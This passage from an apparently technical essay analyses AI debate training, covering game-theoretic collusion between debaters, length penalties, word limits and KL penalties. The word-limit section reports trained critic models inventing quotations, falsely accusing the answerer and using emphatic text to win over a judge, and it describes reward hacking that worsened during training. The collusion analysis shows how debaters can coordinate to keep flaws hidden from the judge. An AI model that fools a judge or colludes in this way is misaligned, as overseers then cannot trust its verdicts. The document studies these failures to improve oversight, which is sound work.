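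If both debaters are penalized only when both object, their rewards sum to 0.2 in that case and 1 otherwise. The interaction part for two objections is 0.2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −0.8, so this version fails the test.

### Rescaling one player's reward

Multiplying a player's whole reward by a positive number multiplies their regret, and every gain or loss from switching, by the same number. No gain or loss changes sign, so exact CCEs stay the same. Suppose a developer doubles Bob's reward, so that Alice gets r and Bob gets 2(1 − r). The rewards add to 2 − r, which usually fails the plain test because the verdict usually has an interaction part. But the sum passes after rescaling, because halving Bob's reward makes it constant again. The debaters therefore have no more opportunity to collude than before.

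Heyman and Gupta show how to find the right factor, if one exists. Take two strategies for each player, a and a′ for Alice and b and b′ for Bob, and compute

A(a, b) − A(a, b′) − A(a′, b) + A(a′, b′).

The same steps give a figure for Bob's reward. The factor for Alice's reward is minus Bob's figure divided by hers, provided hers isn't zero. If the factor is negative, no rescaling will work. If it is positive, multiplying Alice's reward by it gives a new sum to test.

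They demonstrate this on a disguised game of rock-paper-scissors. When both players choose rock, the row player gets −1 and the column player gets 9. When the row player's scissors meet paper, the payoffs are 10 and 6. The players' combined payoff ranges from 0 to 19 across the nine outcomes, so the game does not look zero-sum. For one choice of four outcomes, the row player's figure is −6 and the column player's is 12, which gives a factor of 2. Doubling the row player's payoffs makes the sum separable. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

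Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, report a theorem from Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978) that only these two kinds of change are completely harmless. If a change preserves every player's ranking of mixed strategies against every mix the opponent could play, it must consist of a positive rescaling and a term that depends only on the opponent's play. Moulin and Vial call a game "strategically zero-sum" if such changes can turn it into a zero-sum game.

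Moulin and Vial also studied games with an equilibrium in which both players use every strategy with positive probability. They showed that, for a large class of correlation schemes, correlation cannot improve on that equilibrium if and only if the game is strategically zero-sum. The objection game with the joint charge of 0.4 has such an equilibrium, in which each debater independently objects three quarters of the time and earns 0.275 on average. The figure that determines the factor is −0.4 for both debaters, so the factor is −1 and no rescaling works. As the theorem implies, the debaters can do better by correlating. If they take turns to object, one per debate, each averages 0.5.

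### How far the marginals can drift

Many added terms have an interaction part that is small but not zero. We can bound the damage by repeating the constant-sum proof and keeping track of the sum instead of cancelling it. Let μ be an ε-CCE with marginals p̄ and q̄. The definition gives

A(a′, q̄) ≤ E_μ[A] + ε and B(p̄, b′) ≤ E_μ[B] + ε

for every a′ and b′, where E_μ denotes the average under the joint play. Now suppose the two players drew their strategies independently from the marginals. Alice would earn A(p̄, q̄), and the most she could gain by switching to a fixed strategy is

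G_A = max over a′ of A(a′, q̄) − A(p̄, q̄).

Define G_B for Bob in the same way. Adding the two inequalities and subtracting S(p̄, q̄) from both sides gives

G_A + G_B ≤ 2ε + (E_μ[S] − S(p̄, q̄)).

The expression in brackets, the correlation gain, is the expected sum of rewards under the actual joint play minus the expected sum if each player drew independently from its own marginal. Neither G_A nor G_B can be negative, so if the correlation gain is C, the marginals form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε + C.

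One-player parts contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel, so C depends only on the interaction part. If h varies by at most δ across all pairs of strategies, C is at most δ. For example, suppose the interaction part of a format reward varies by at most 0.02 and each debater has an average regret of 0.01. Then the two debaters' gains from deviating from the marginals total at most 0.04, however correlated their play is.

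The two sides are equal if we replace ε with each player's actual regret. At the crossing, the drivers' total is 1 with the traffic light and −2 with independent draws, so the correlation gain is 3. A driver who draws at random averages −1 and could gain 1 by always stopping, so the two drivers' gains from stopping add up to 2. This is less than 3 because following the light is strictly better than any fixed move. Each driver's regret is −0.5, and 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.

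Play can be harmful even when the correlation gain is zero. In the objection game with a joint charge of 0.4, Alice could always object while Bob always stays silent. Neither would gain by switching, and the correlation gain is zero because their play isn't random. Yet the judge never hears about the flaw in Alice's answer. Reaching an equilibrium is a much weaker result here than in a constant-sum game, where all equilibria give Alice the same payoff.

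### When both debaters pay for a double objection

Let d be the penalty subtracted from each debater's reward when both object. If Bob stays silent, Alice gets 0.8 for objecting and 0.5 for silence. If Bob objects, she gets 0.5 − d for objecting and 0.2 for silence. When d is below 0.3, objecting is better in both cases, so the only CCE is for both always to object, even though the sum isn't separable. When d is above 0.3, each debater prefers to object when the other is silent and to stay silent when the other objects, which puts them in much the same position as the two drivers.

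At d = 0.4, the following joint play is a CCE:

| | Bob objects | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice objects | 0 | 3/7 |
| Alice stays silent | 3/7 | 1/7 |

Each debater averages 0.5. Bob objects in 3/7 of debates, so if Alice always objected, she would earn (3/7) × 0.1 + (4/7) × 0.8 = 0.5, which is no improvement. If she always stayed silent, she would earn about 0.371. The same holds for Bob, so both have zero regret. The judge hears about at most one flaw in each debate, and about neither in one debate out of seven.

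The marginals alone are not an equilibrium. If both debaters independently objected with probability 3/7, both would object in 9/49 of debates and lose a combined 0.8 each time. Their average total would drop from 1 to 0.853, so the correlation gain is 0.147. Each would average 0.4265 and could raise that to 0.5 by always objecting. These two gains of 0.0735 add up to 0.147, which equals the bound when ε is zero.

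No CCE at this charge has more mutual silence. Let x be the share of debates in which both object and y the share in which exactly one does. Averaged over the two debaters, the joint play earns 0.5 − dx, and always objecting would earn 0.8 − (0.3 + d)(x + y/2). For the joint play to be at least as good, we need

0.3x + (0.3 + d)y/2 ≥ 0.3.

When d is above 0.3, debates with one objection count for more in this condition than debates with two, so the debaters can stay silent together most often if they never both object. The largest possible share of mutual silence is then (d − 0.3)/(d + 0.3), which is 1/7 when d is 0.4, 1/4 at 0.5 and 1/3 at 0.6.

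If training is imperfect, a charge slightly below the 0.3 threshold can already cause problems. Suppose d = 0.28 and the debaters take turns objecting, one in odd-numbered debates and the other in even-numbered ones. Each averages 0.5. A debater who always objected would earn 0.22 half the time and 0.8 the other half, an average of 0.51. Each debater's regret is therefore only 0.01 per debate, so training that stops at this level might never remove the pattern, even though objecting is the better choice in every debate. Without the charge, the regret from taking turns would be 0.15 per debate. A developer who relies on objecting being dominant should therefore keep the charge well below the threshold.

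Having the debaters speak in turn doesn't solve the problem. If Alice speaks first and objects, Bob can see that a second objection would leave him with 0.1 instead of 0.2, so he stays silent. Alice can expect this and objects, so only one flaw comes out per debate, even without any correlation. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, note that when only one player controls each state, CCEs reduce to Nash equilibria if the joint policy depends only on the current state. The result holds without a constant sum, but it gives only a Nash equilibrium, and when the debaters take turns in this game, every equilibrium leaves a flaw unmentioned in at least some debates. For a related class of games, Farina and colleagues also point out that no-regret learning produces a less restricted kind of play, equivalent to drawing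 a shared random seed at the start. The seed can link the players' moves across different states, much as the round number does in debate training.

### Games that fail the test without allowing collusion

Below d = 0.3 the objection game fails the separability test, with or without rescaling, yet it has only one CCE. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg give an exact condition for when this happens. Let (a\*, b\*) be the outcome the developer wants. It is the only CCE if and only if there are positive weights w and w′ such that, for every other outcome (a, b),

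w [A(a, b) − A(a\*, b)] + w′ [B(a, b) − B(a, b\*)] < 0.

Each bracket compares what a player gets with what it would have got by using the desired strategy against the same opponent. If the weighted total is negative for every other outcome, it is also negative on average for any joint play that includes such outcomes. At least one player would then gain by always using the desired strategy, so the joint play cannot be a CCE.

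In the objection game, suppose the weights are equal and the desired outcome is that both debaters object. If both stay silent, each gets 0.5 but could have got 0.8 by objecting, so the total difference is −0.6. If only one stays silent, that debater gets 0.2 but could have got 0.5 − d by objecting, so the total is d − 0.3. Both totals are negative exactly when d is below 0.3. This condition is weaker than requiring a dominant strategy. In another of Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's examples, two drivers decide whether to pay for parking, and an inspector can fine only one of them. Once the fine is more than twice the parking fee, paying is the only CCE, even if the fine is still too low to make paying dominant.

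They also prove a result for contests, in which two players compete for shares of a fixed prize and each player's effort reduces its own payoff. If such a contest has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and either would do strictly worse by switching alone, that equilibrium is the only CCE. The proof assumes only one thing about the prize, that the two shares add to a constant. Debate has this form when the judge divides a reward of 1 between the debaters and each debater's payoff is reduced by an amount that depends only on its own strategy. The players cannot agree to save effort and split the prize. In a standard example with a prize of 1, where each player's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, both put in 0.25 units of effort. Each would still get half the prize if both put in almost no effort, but no CCE allows this.

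A unique CCE of this kind remains unique after a small enough change to the rewards, because the strict inequality still holds. The allowable change depends on how far the weighted total is from zero. However, the result covers only exact CCEs, and the turn-taking at d = 0.28 shows that much of the guarantee can be lost when players have even a little regret.

A game whose equilibrium requires randomising rarely has only one CCE. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that this happens only when exactly two players randomise, each between two strategies, as in matching pennies. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, so it allows the correlated play described earlier.

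### More than two players

Kalogiannis and Panageas's three-player game showed that, with three players, a constant total payoff isn't always enough to make the marginals of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues describe a large class of games in which they do, called zero-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and its payoff is the sum of the results. The game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all the players always add to zero.

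The separate games don't each need a constant sum. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector watches one exit in its own area. An evader wins one unit if nobody watches the chosen exit. Otherwise, the inspector responsible for that exit wins that unit. The total always equals the number of evaders, although a single pair's payoffs need not add to a constant.

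Other protections disappear with more players, because different equilibria can then give the same player different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy need not be minimax. Cai and colleagues give a three-player game in which one player gets its highest guaranteed payoff by choosing heads and tails equally often, but does not do so in any equilibrium. A group of debaters who argue in pairs might fit the polymatrix form, but a debate with a judge trained as a third player probably would not, because whether the verdict is right depends on both debaters' arguments together.

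*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) extends the idea to games that only approximately split into two-player constant-sum games. In such games, if any approximate equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in each of the two-player games, a no-regret algorithm that trains against copies of itself produces a strategy that new opponents can exploit only to a limited extent.

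### Regret-free collusion in an auction

A first-price auction shows how much two players can take from a third party when their joint reward isn't fixed. The highest bidder wins the item and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1, and both know this. In a Nash equilibrium the winner pays 1, so the seller gets the full value and neither bidder profits.

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, construct a CCE that is far worse for the seller. Both bidders always make the same bid, which varies from one auction to the next, and each wins half the time at every price. The probability that the shared bid is at most x is

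F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x), for x from 0 to 1 − 1/e,

where e is about 2.718. Under this distribution both bid 0 in about 37% of auctions, and they never bid more than about 0.63. The seller receives 1 − 2/e on average, or about 0.264, and each bidder keeps 1/e, or about 0.368.

Neither bidder can gain by switching to a fixed bid. A bidder who always bids x wins with probability F(x) and then keeps 1 − x. The product is 1/e for every x in the range, which is what the bidder already earns. A bidder who bids above the range always wins but pays more than necessary, and so earns less. Both bidders therefore have zero regret, and neither has to threaten the other. Feldman and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for the seller, who receives at least 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value in any CCE of a first-price auction.

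The bidders' total is 1 minus the price, which is the higher of the two bids, so the total depends on both strategies together. If each bidder drew a bid independently from F, the average price would rise from 0.264 to about 0.400. The correlation gain is therefore about 0.135, close to the figure for the objection game. The seller is in a similar position to the judge, as the outside party who loses when the players gain.

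A stricter standard of learning would protect the seller. Feldman and colleagues show that the seller receives at least the second-highest value in every correlated equilibrium, where players may reconsider after seeing their recommendation. A bidder advised to bid low knows that the other bidder will bid low too, and can win cheaply by bidding slightly higher. The same remedy fails in the objection game because, as Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show, every CCE is also a correlated equilibrium when each player has only two strategies. In the CCE at d = 0.4, a debater advised to stay silent knows that the other will object three times out of four. Silence and objecting then both earn 0.275 on average, so the debater has no reason to object instead.

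## Length penalties and word limits

Developers limit how much debaters write mainly because judges can favour an argument for its length rather than its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for this with 50 pairs of responses in which one response is a copy of the other padded with elaboration but no new facts. A judge that ignores length would score zero on the paper's bias measure. Three judge models, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, scored 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24 in favour of the padding. They also preferred a complete response to a shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they favoured padding despite being able to recognise real content.

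The evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions, but warns against generalising from one rubric and one way of measuring length. Neither result shows how a judge performs against a model trained to beat it. Training favours whatever wins, so even a small bias can matter more as training continues.

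Kenton and colleagues saw this happen in their early runs without word limits, where Alice's accuracy collapsed. This was probably because, if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, a correct answer earns her no more than a wrong one, so training doesn't push her towards correct answers. They now think debate training will end with the players hacking the judge unless the rules restrict them.

### Limits of 50 to 150 words

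Their remedy was a word limit on every turn except Alice's solution, including her rebuttal if she gets one. Bob's prompt sets the limit at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess. The limit doesn't apply to hidden reasoning, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees, so Bob can think for as long as he likes before he writes. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first response at deployment and discard the rest of the debate, so the limit isn't meant to save users' time, and Bob's words matter only for their effect on the verdict.

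When Kenton and colleagues trained the same model against the reference answers, its accuracy peaked at 77.3%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% without a critic. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts without a critic and training on the reference answers. The comparison uses only three runs for the baseline, four for debate and one for the reference answers. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

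Three of the four debate runs differed in their word limit, and the fourth used a different prompt. All four reached similar peak accuracy, so the limit doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy between 50 and 150 words. But at 150 words, Bob turned to bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

The limits didn't make Bob honest either. Some of his critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, but others picked at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to give its verdict in under fifty words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a short rebuttal brought her accuracy nearly back to the level of the two-turn debate with the stronger judge. This suggests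 that a developer who wants the judge to hear more could add a short turn instead of allowing longer ones, although the experiment didn't compare the two.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another group, which trained a Qwen3-30B model on easier mathematics problems. There too, the answering model became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse as training went on. That group had capped the debaters' reasoning at 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to weaken a model that could already solve most of the problems. A cap on reasoning evidently doesn't substitute for a short limit on what the judge reads. But the experiments also differed in their models, data and training method, so we can't attribute the different outcomes to word limits alone.

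### Charging Bob for every check

A limit leaves the rewards alone as long as Bob stays within it, whereas a price on every word changes them in every debate. Consider the checking game, in which Alice gives a sound or a flawed answer and Bob either checks it or lets it pass. A price of 0.1 per 100 words would make a 150-word critique cost 0.15. If Bob pays this for every check, the rewards are as follows, with Alice's first:

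| | Bob checks | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.9, −0.05 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Flawed answer | 0.2, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.05 |

The rewards add up to 0.85 when Bob checks and to 1 when he doesn't. This sum is separable because it depends only on his choice, so the collapse still occurs and the debaters can't profit from correlating their play.

Honesty still suffers, for the same reason as with the charge of 0.03 in the previous section. Catching a flaw is worth 0.75 to Bob, so for a charge of c, the equilibrium share of flawed answers is

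p = c/0.75.

With a penalty of 0.15, Alice's answer is flawed 20% of the time. Bob checks her answer in one debate out of 15, so in 18.7% of all debates the judge rules on a flawed answer that Bob has not checked.

Bob checks one answer in 15 regardless of the charge, because his rate depends on Alice's payoffs and not on his own. Doubling the charge to 0.3 doubles the share of flawed answers to 40%, but a developer who monitored only the number of objections would see no change. If the charge exceeds 0.75, however, Bob never checks and every answer is flawed.

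With average regrets of 0.01, the length penalty raises the upper bound on the rate of flawed answers from 2.9% to 22.9%. With the penalty, both players also randomise in equilibrium, so their play may cycle, and the final checkpoint's rate of flawed answers could be well above 20%.

All this assumes that Bob takes the penalty before he knows whether Alice's answer is flawed. Suppose instead that he can check it in his hidden reasoning without a penalty, and loses 0.15 only when he writes up a flaw. Checking a sound answer then leaves his reward unchanged, and checking a flawed one still gains him 0.6. Alice again gives only sound answers in equilibrium, and with regrets of 0.01, at most 3.2% of her answers can be flawed. The sum of their rewards is no longer separable, since Bob takes the penalty only if Alice's answer is flawed and he checks it. But multiplying Alice's reward by 0.8 makes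 the sum separable again, so this version passes the test after rescaling.

What matters, then, is whether the price covers Bob's reasoning or only his critique. Penalties designed for single models often cover everything the model writes. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), for example, a model multiplies d numbers together and earns

1 if the answer is correct, minus λ × (length of the output)/d.

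A formula like this would penalize Bob for looking for flaws as well as for reporting them if it were applied to his whole output. Kenton and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by not counting hidden reasoning. Bob can also learn to tell, before he writes, whether Alice's answer has a flaw. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded him directly for classifying her answers as correct or incorrect, he became reasonably good at it.

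The multiplication experiment also shows that a length penalty can come too early in training. The penalty made a model both accurate and quick once the model had trained long enough to produce correct answers of medium length, but applying it to an earlier checkpoint made training fail. A critic that hasn't yet learned to find flaws may likewise respond to a length penalty by saying nothing.

### When one debater's length depends on the other's

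In a debate with several turns, how much a debater writes also depends on the opponent, because debaters need to answer accusations. Something similar happens in *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotionally difficult conversations with a simulated user. The untrained model's replies grew from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth, which the paper links to the user becoming more difficult. After reinforcement learning, the growth largely disappeared, although the reward had no length term. These conversations weren't debates, and some of the growth may come from the turn number alone, but the results suggest that we can't treat length as each speaker's own choice.

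The objection game, in which a lone objector wins by 0.8 to 0.2 and otherwise each debater gets 0.5, shows what this can do. Let each debater write 100 words if both stay silent, 200 if one objects, and 500 if both do, at a price of λ per 100 words. With λ = 0.15, the rewards are:

| | Words each | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only Alice objects | 200 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
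| Both object | 500 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

We can split each debater's word count the same way as the sum of rewards. Each debater writes 100 words by default, plus 100 to make an objection and 100 to reply to the opponent's. When both object, these parts add up to 300 words, but each debater writes 500. The other 200 are the interaction part, 500 − 200 − 200 + 100, and appear only when each debater has to attack and defend at once. The length penalty applies to both debaters, so the interaction part of the summed reward is −4λ.

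If Bob stays silent, objecting raises Alice's reward by 0.3 − λ. If he objects, her objection lengthens her side of the debate from 200 words to 500, so it raises her reward by only 0.3 − 3λ. Objecting is therefore better in both cases if λ is below 0.1. If her objection added only 100 words in both cases, this limit would be 0.3.

At λ = 0.15, each debater prefers to stay silent when the other objects. It is then a CCE for only Alice to object in a third of debates, only Bob in another third, and neither in the rest. Each debater earns 0.25 on average. Alice would earn the same 0.25 by always objecting and only 0.2 by always staying silent, so she has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob. The judge never hears about both flaws, and in a third of debates hears about neither.

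The reward change does both kinds of harm here. It changes what is worth doing, so even if the debaters choose independently, each objects only half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and both are silent in a quarter of debates. Correlation then raises mutual silence to a third of debates and doubles each debater's reward, from 0.125 to 0.25. The correlation gain is smaller than that increase, at 0.067, because it is measured against independent play in which each debater objects at the joint play's rate of a third, not half.

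The largest share of mutual silence that a CCE allows is

(3λ − 0.3)/(λ + 0.3), for λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

This is 1/7 at λ = 0.12 and 3/5 at λ = 0.2. Above λ = 0.3, both debaters always stay silent and no longer need to coordinate. As with the joint charge, a penalty slightly below the threshold gives little protection if training is imperfect. At λ = 0.09, debaters who take turns objecting have an average regret of only 0.015.

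### A price, a limit or a cut-off

A penalty that applies only above a limit avoids most of this. If both debaters stay within the limit, their rewards add to 1 and the original proof applies. If they sometimes exceed it, the sum falls below 1 by the total penalty. The correlation gain is then at most the average total penalty when each debater draws a strategy independently from its own marginal. If that average is 0.005 and each debater's regret is 0.01, the debaters' gains from deviating from the marginals total at most 0.025. A per-word penalty doesn't allow such a small bound, because it applies in every debate.

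However, a limit protects against collusion only if debaters can meet it without giving up their objections. Suppose the limit in the objection game is 200 words, with a charge of κ for each 100 words over it, and two debaters who both object still need 500 words each. Each loses 3κ when both object and nothing otherwise, which is the joint charge from the previous section with d = 3κ. At κ = 0.15, the debaters can reach a CCE in which both stay silent in a fifth of debates. If they can object just as persuasively within 200 words, they lose nothing and the problem disappears.

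Developers also combine a soft penalty with a hard cut-off. For example, in training the reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), a soft penalty lowers the reward as a response approaches the maximum length. The simplest hard rule gives the normal reward up to the limit and zero above it. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats this rule as a special case of a length reward. One variant, ThinkPrune, tightens the limit in three stages, from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048, with each stage continuing from the last checkpoint.

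When a single model exceeds the word limit, the developer can simply give it a reward of 0. In debate, the developer must also decide what the opponent gets. If Bob exceeds the limit and receives 0 while Alice keeps her reward r, the rewards add to r, which varies from one debate to another. If Bob instead forfeits and Alice receives 1, the rewards still add to 1. When both exceed the limit, each can receive 0.5. A drawback of forfeits is that Alice wins them even when her answer is flawed.

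The alternative is to cut the text off at the limit and let the judge rule on what remains. The judge still divides a reward of 1, so the sum is constant for every transcript, including those that ran over. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Sum of the debaters' rewards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price on every word | Varies with total length | Debaters save words by not objecting |
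| Penalty above a limit | 1 if both comply | Reopens collusion if objections don't fit |
| Zero for an overrun, opponent unaffected | 1 if both comply | Total varies after an overrun |
| Forfeit for an overrun | Always 1 | Flawed answers can win by forfeit |
| Text cut off at the limit | Always 1 | The judge may miss the point of a critique |

A hard length cap can leave many responses unfinished. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) tested models that write critiques of images. With a cap of 200 tokens, three verbose models stopped mid-sentence in 21%, 38% and 92% of their critiques. Prompts that asked for 30 to 60 words didn't keep every model within that range either, and average lengths ran from 48 to 118 words depending on the model. These models had not been rewarded in training for keeping to the limit, though. Debaters that lose whenever their best point falls past the cut-off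 should learn to put it first.

Debaters may learn slowly under tight word limits. *DLER* (2025), a study of length penalties for reasoning models, finds that tighter cut-offs make the reward noisier. As the limit fell from 16,000 tokens to 4,000, the average variance in reward among answers to the same question rose from 0.29 to 0.40. Accuracy declined under GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, but became stable when the researchers normalised rewards across the whole batch instead. In debate, this noise would tend to leave more regret.

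A developer can also apply the length penalty to the judge instead of the debaters. In the human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decides when to stop, and the judge's score falls by 0.05 for each round. The debaters still have a reason to be concise, since the judge has limited patience. The penalty doesn't change either debater's reward, so it can't stop their rewards from summing to a constant. A frozen model used as a judge won't respond to a score, however, so a developer would have to write the stopping rule into the protocol.

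### What a short critique can leave out

Keeping the sum of the debaters' rewards constant doesn't ensure that the judge hears enough. One reason Irving and colleagues had to expect short critiques to work is that a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. One of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts supports this. Alice had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob, limited to 100 words, replied that it couldn't, because a cubic equation would then have only one real root and the problem required three positive ones. The judge correctly ruled against Alice.

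Bob's critique gave no proof of his claim about the roots, but the judge worked through the algebra and proved it. A weaker judge would have had to trust Bob's claim, and in other debates Bob was bluffing. In these experiments, the judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, not whether her reasoning is. Kenton and colleagues point out that finding a bad step may not show whether the answer is correct, so the judge may still have to solve the problem on its own.

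Some flaws take longer to explain, and Alice can choose which kind to include. With invented numbers again, suppose that Alice's reward when Bob attacks her answer is:

| | No limit | 100-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flaw that takes 50 words to explain | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Flaw that takes 400 words to explain | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Without a word limit, Bob wins by padding, whatever Alice writes. A limit lets sound answers beat simple flaws by a wide margin, but an answer with the intricate flaw still does slightly better than a sound one. If the flawed answer also earns 0.95 when Bob lets it pass, it becomes Alice's only minimax strategy. Most flaws are easy to explain, but training can move Alice towards the ones that aren't. No test of the sum of the rewards would detect this problem, because they still add to 1.

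A limit can also reward a debater for wasting the opponent's words. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed debates before a judge who can take in only limited information. Even in their simple model, debaters have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their limits may stop Bob from explaining subtle errors, and they would like to find rules that prevent judge hacking without this drawback.

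A length penalty has an advantage over a word limit here, because it lets Bob use more words where they help him most. At 0.1 per 100 words, he would lose 0.4 for explaining the intricate flaw. If a full explanation cuts Alice's reward from 0.95 to 0.2, he gains 0.75 and still comes out 0.35 ahead. If he needed 1,000 words of padding to beat a sound answer, he would lose 1, which is more than any verdict is worth to him. If Bob writes a single critique and is penalized only for what the judge reads, the penalty could therefore deter padding without ruling out long explanations. But it fails if 400 words of padding are enough to beat a sound answer.

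A length penalty may also cut useful work. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports that adding one to reinforcement learning lowered a model's accuracy on a multi-turn search benchmark from 29.5% to 22.6%. The penalty shortened responses to hard questions as well as easy ones. One version of the paper's alternative, a form of distillation, shortened responses to easy questions just as much, left those to hard questions slightly longer than before, and reached 30.7% accuracy. A critic under a length penalty might similarly leave out the flaws that take the most work to explain. Once Alice can reply, the penalty also brings back the coupled penalties of the objection game, so debaters can again gain by staying silent.

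## KL penalties that tie debaters to a reference model

A word limit blocks one way of fooling the judge. Developers who train language models on human or AI feedback often add a broader safeguard, which charges the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The size of the charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Alice's policy p uses strategy a with probability p(a), and the reference μ uses it with probability μ(a), the divergence is

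KL(p‖μ) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/μ(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when Alice's policy is identical to the reference model's, and it grows as she does more of what the reference rarely does. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A debater who always does something that the reference does one time in 20 has a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats.

### One saddle point

Consider first a one-shot game, in which each debater commits to a policy without seeing what the other writes. Let μ be Alice's reference, ν Bob's reference and τ the strength of the penalty. One model can serve as both references if it gets a different prompt for each role. The debaters' objectives are

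Alice: maximise r(p, q) − τ KL(p‖μ)

Bob: maximise 1 − r(p, q) − τ KL(q‖ν).

Each penalty depends only on the debater's own policy, so the sum of the rewards passes the separability test, with whole policies as the strategies. We can therefore add Bob's penalty to Alice's reward, and hers to his, without changing what either should do. Alice's reward becomes

V(p, q) = r(p, q) − τ KL(p‖μ) + τ KL(q‖ν),

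and Bob's becomes 1 − V. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use this form for a game in which two models answer the same prompt and a third model predicts which answer people would prefer. They prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The reason, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, is that the penalties make V strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. The equilibrium is therefore a single saddle point, where V is at its highest along Alice's choices and at its lowest along Bob's.

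At the saddle point, the two policies satisfy

p(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(r(a, q)/τ) and q(b) ∝ ν(b) exp(−r(p, b)/τ).

Under the KL penalty, each debater starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward strategies that do better against the opponent. Every strategy with nonzero probability in the reference keeps a nonzero probability, so the debater still sometimes plays the reference's bad strategies.

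The penalty also makes low regret more informative. Let (p\*, q\*) be the saddle point and V\* its value. If Bob plays q\* and Alice uses some other policy p, she loses exactly τ KL(p‖p\*), and the same holds for Bob with the roles reversed. Now suppose each debater's average regret, counting the penalties, is at most ε. Alice could have used p\* throughout and Bob could have used q\*, so

V\* + τ × average KL(qₜ‖q\*) ≤ average V + ε

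average V ≤ V\* − τ × average KL(pₜ‖p\*) + ε.

Adding the two lines gives

average KL(pₜ‖p\*) + average KL(qₜ‖q\*) ≤ 2ε/τ.

This bound applies to the policies the debaters used from round to round, whereas the earlier proof constrained only their averages. With zero regret, both debaters play the saddle point in every round, so there are no changes over time for them to correlate. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 nats, and each debater's probability of any behaviour is on average within 10 percentage points of its equilibrium value. At τ = 0.01, that margin grows to 32 points, which is too wide to be much use.

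### The checking game with a reference

The debaters can't collude in this game, but the saddle point leans towards the reference. In the checking game, suppose the reference gives flawed answers 30% of the time as Alice and checks 5% of the time as Bob. Let f be the trained Alice's share of flawed answers and c the trained Bob's share of checks. The fixed-point equations become

f/(1 − f) = (0.3/0.7) exp((0.05 − 0.75c)/τ)

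c/(1 − c) = (0.05/0.95) exp(0.75f/τ).

At τ = 0.1, the solution has 17.3% flawed answers and 16.2% checks. At τ = 0.01, it has 1.2% flawed answers and 11.4% checks. Without the penalty, Alice gives no flawed answers at equilibrium.

This is hard to predict from the size of the penalties. At τ = 0.1, Alice loses about 0.004 per debate to the KL penalty and Bob about 0.009, so a developer who saw only those figures might think the penalty was too weak to matter.

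Changing either reference changes the share of flawed answers at equilibrium:

| Alice's reference | Bob's reference | Flawed at τ = 0.1 | Flawed at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% flawed | 5% checks | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| 10% flawed | 5% checks | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| 30% flawed | 20% checks | 7.0% | 0.002% |

When the penalty is weak, making the reference model a better critic helps far more than making it a better answerer. A reference that checks 5% of answers falls short of the 6.7% needed to make flawed answers unprofitable. Only the reward for catching flaws can raise Bob's checking rate enough, so some flaws have to remain. A reference that checks 20% already makes flawed answers unprofitable. This suggests that a developer who plans to use a KL penalty should first train the reference to criticise.

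The same problem is more serious for critiques that the reference would almost never write. Suppose the reference would make a certain kind of objection once in a million debates. If Bob always makes it, his divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than he could gain from any verdict. At τ = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.138, so he clearly benefits from making an objection that gains him 0.75.

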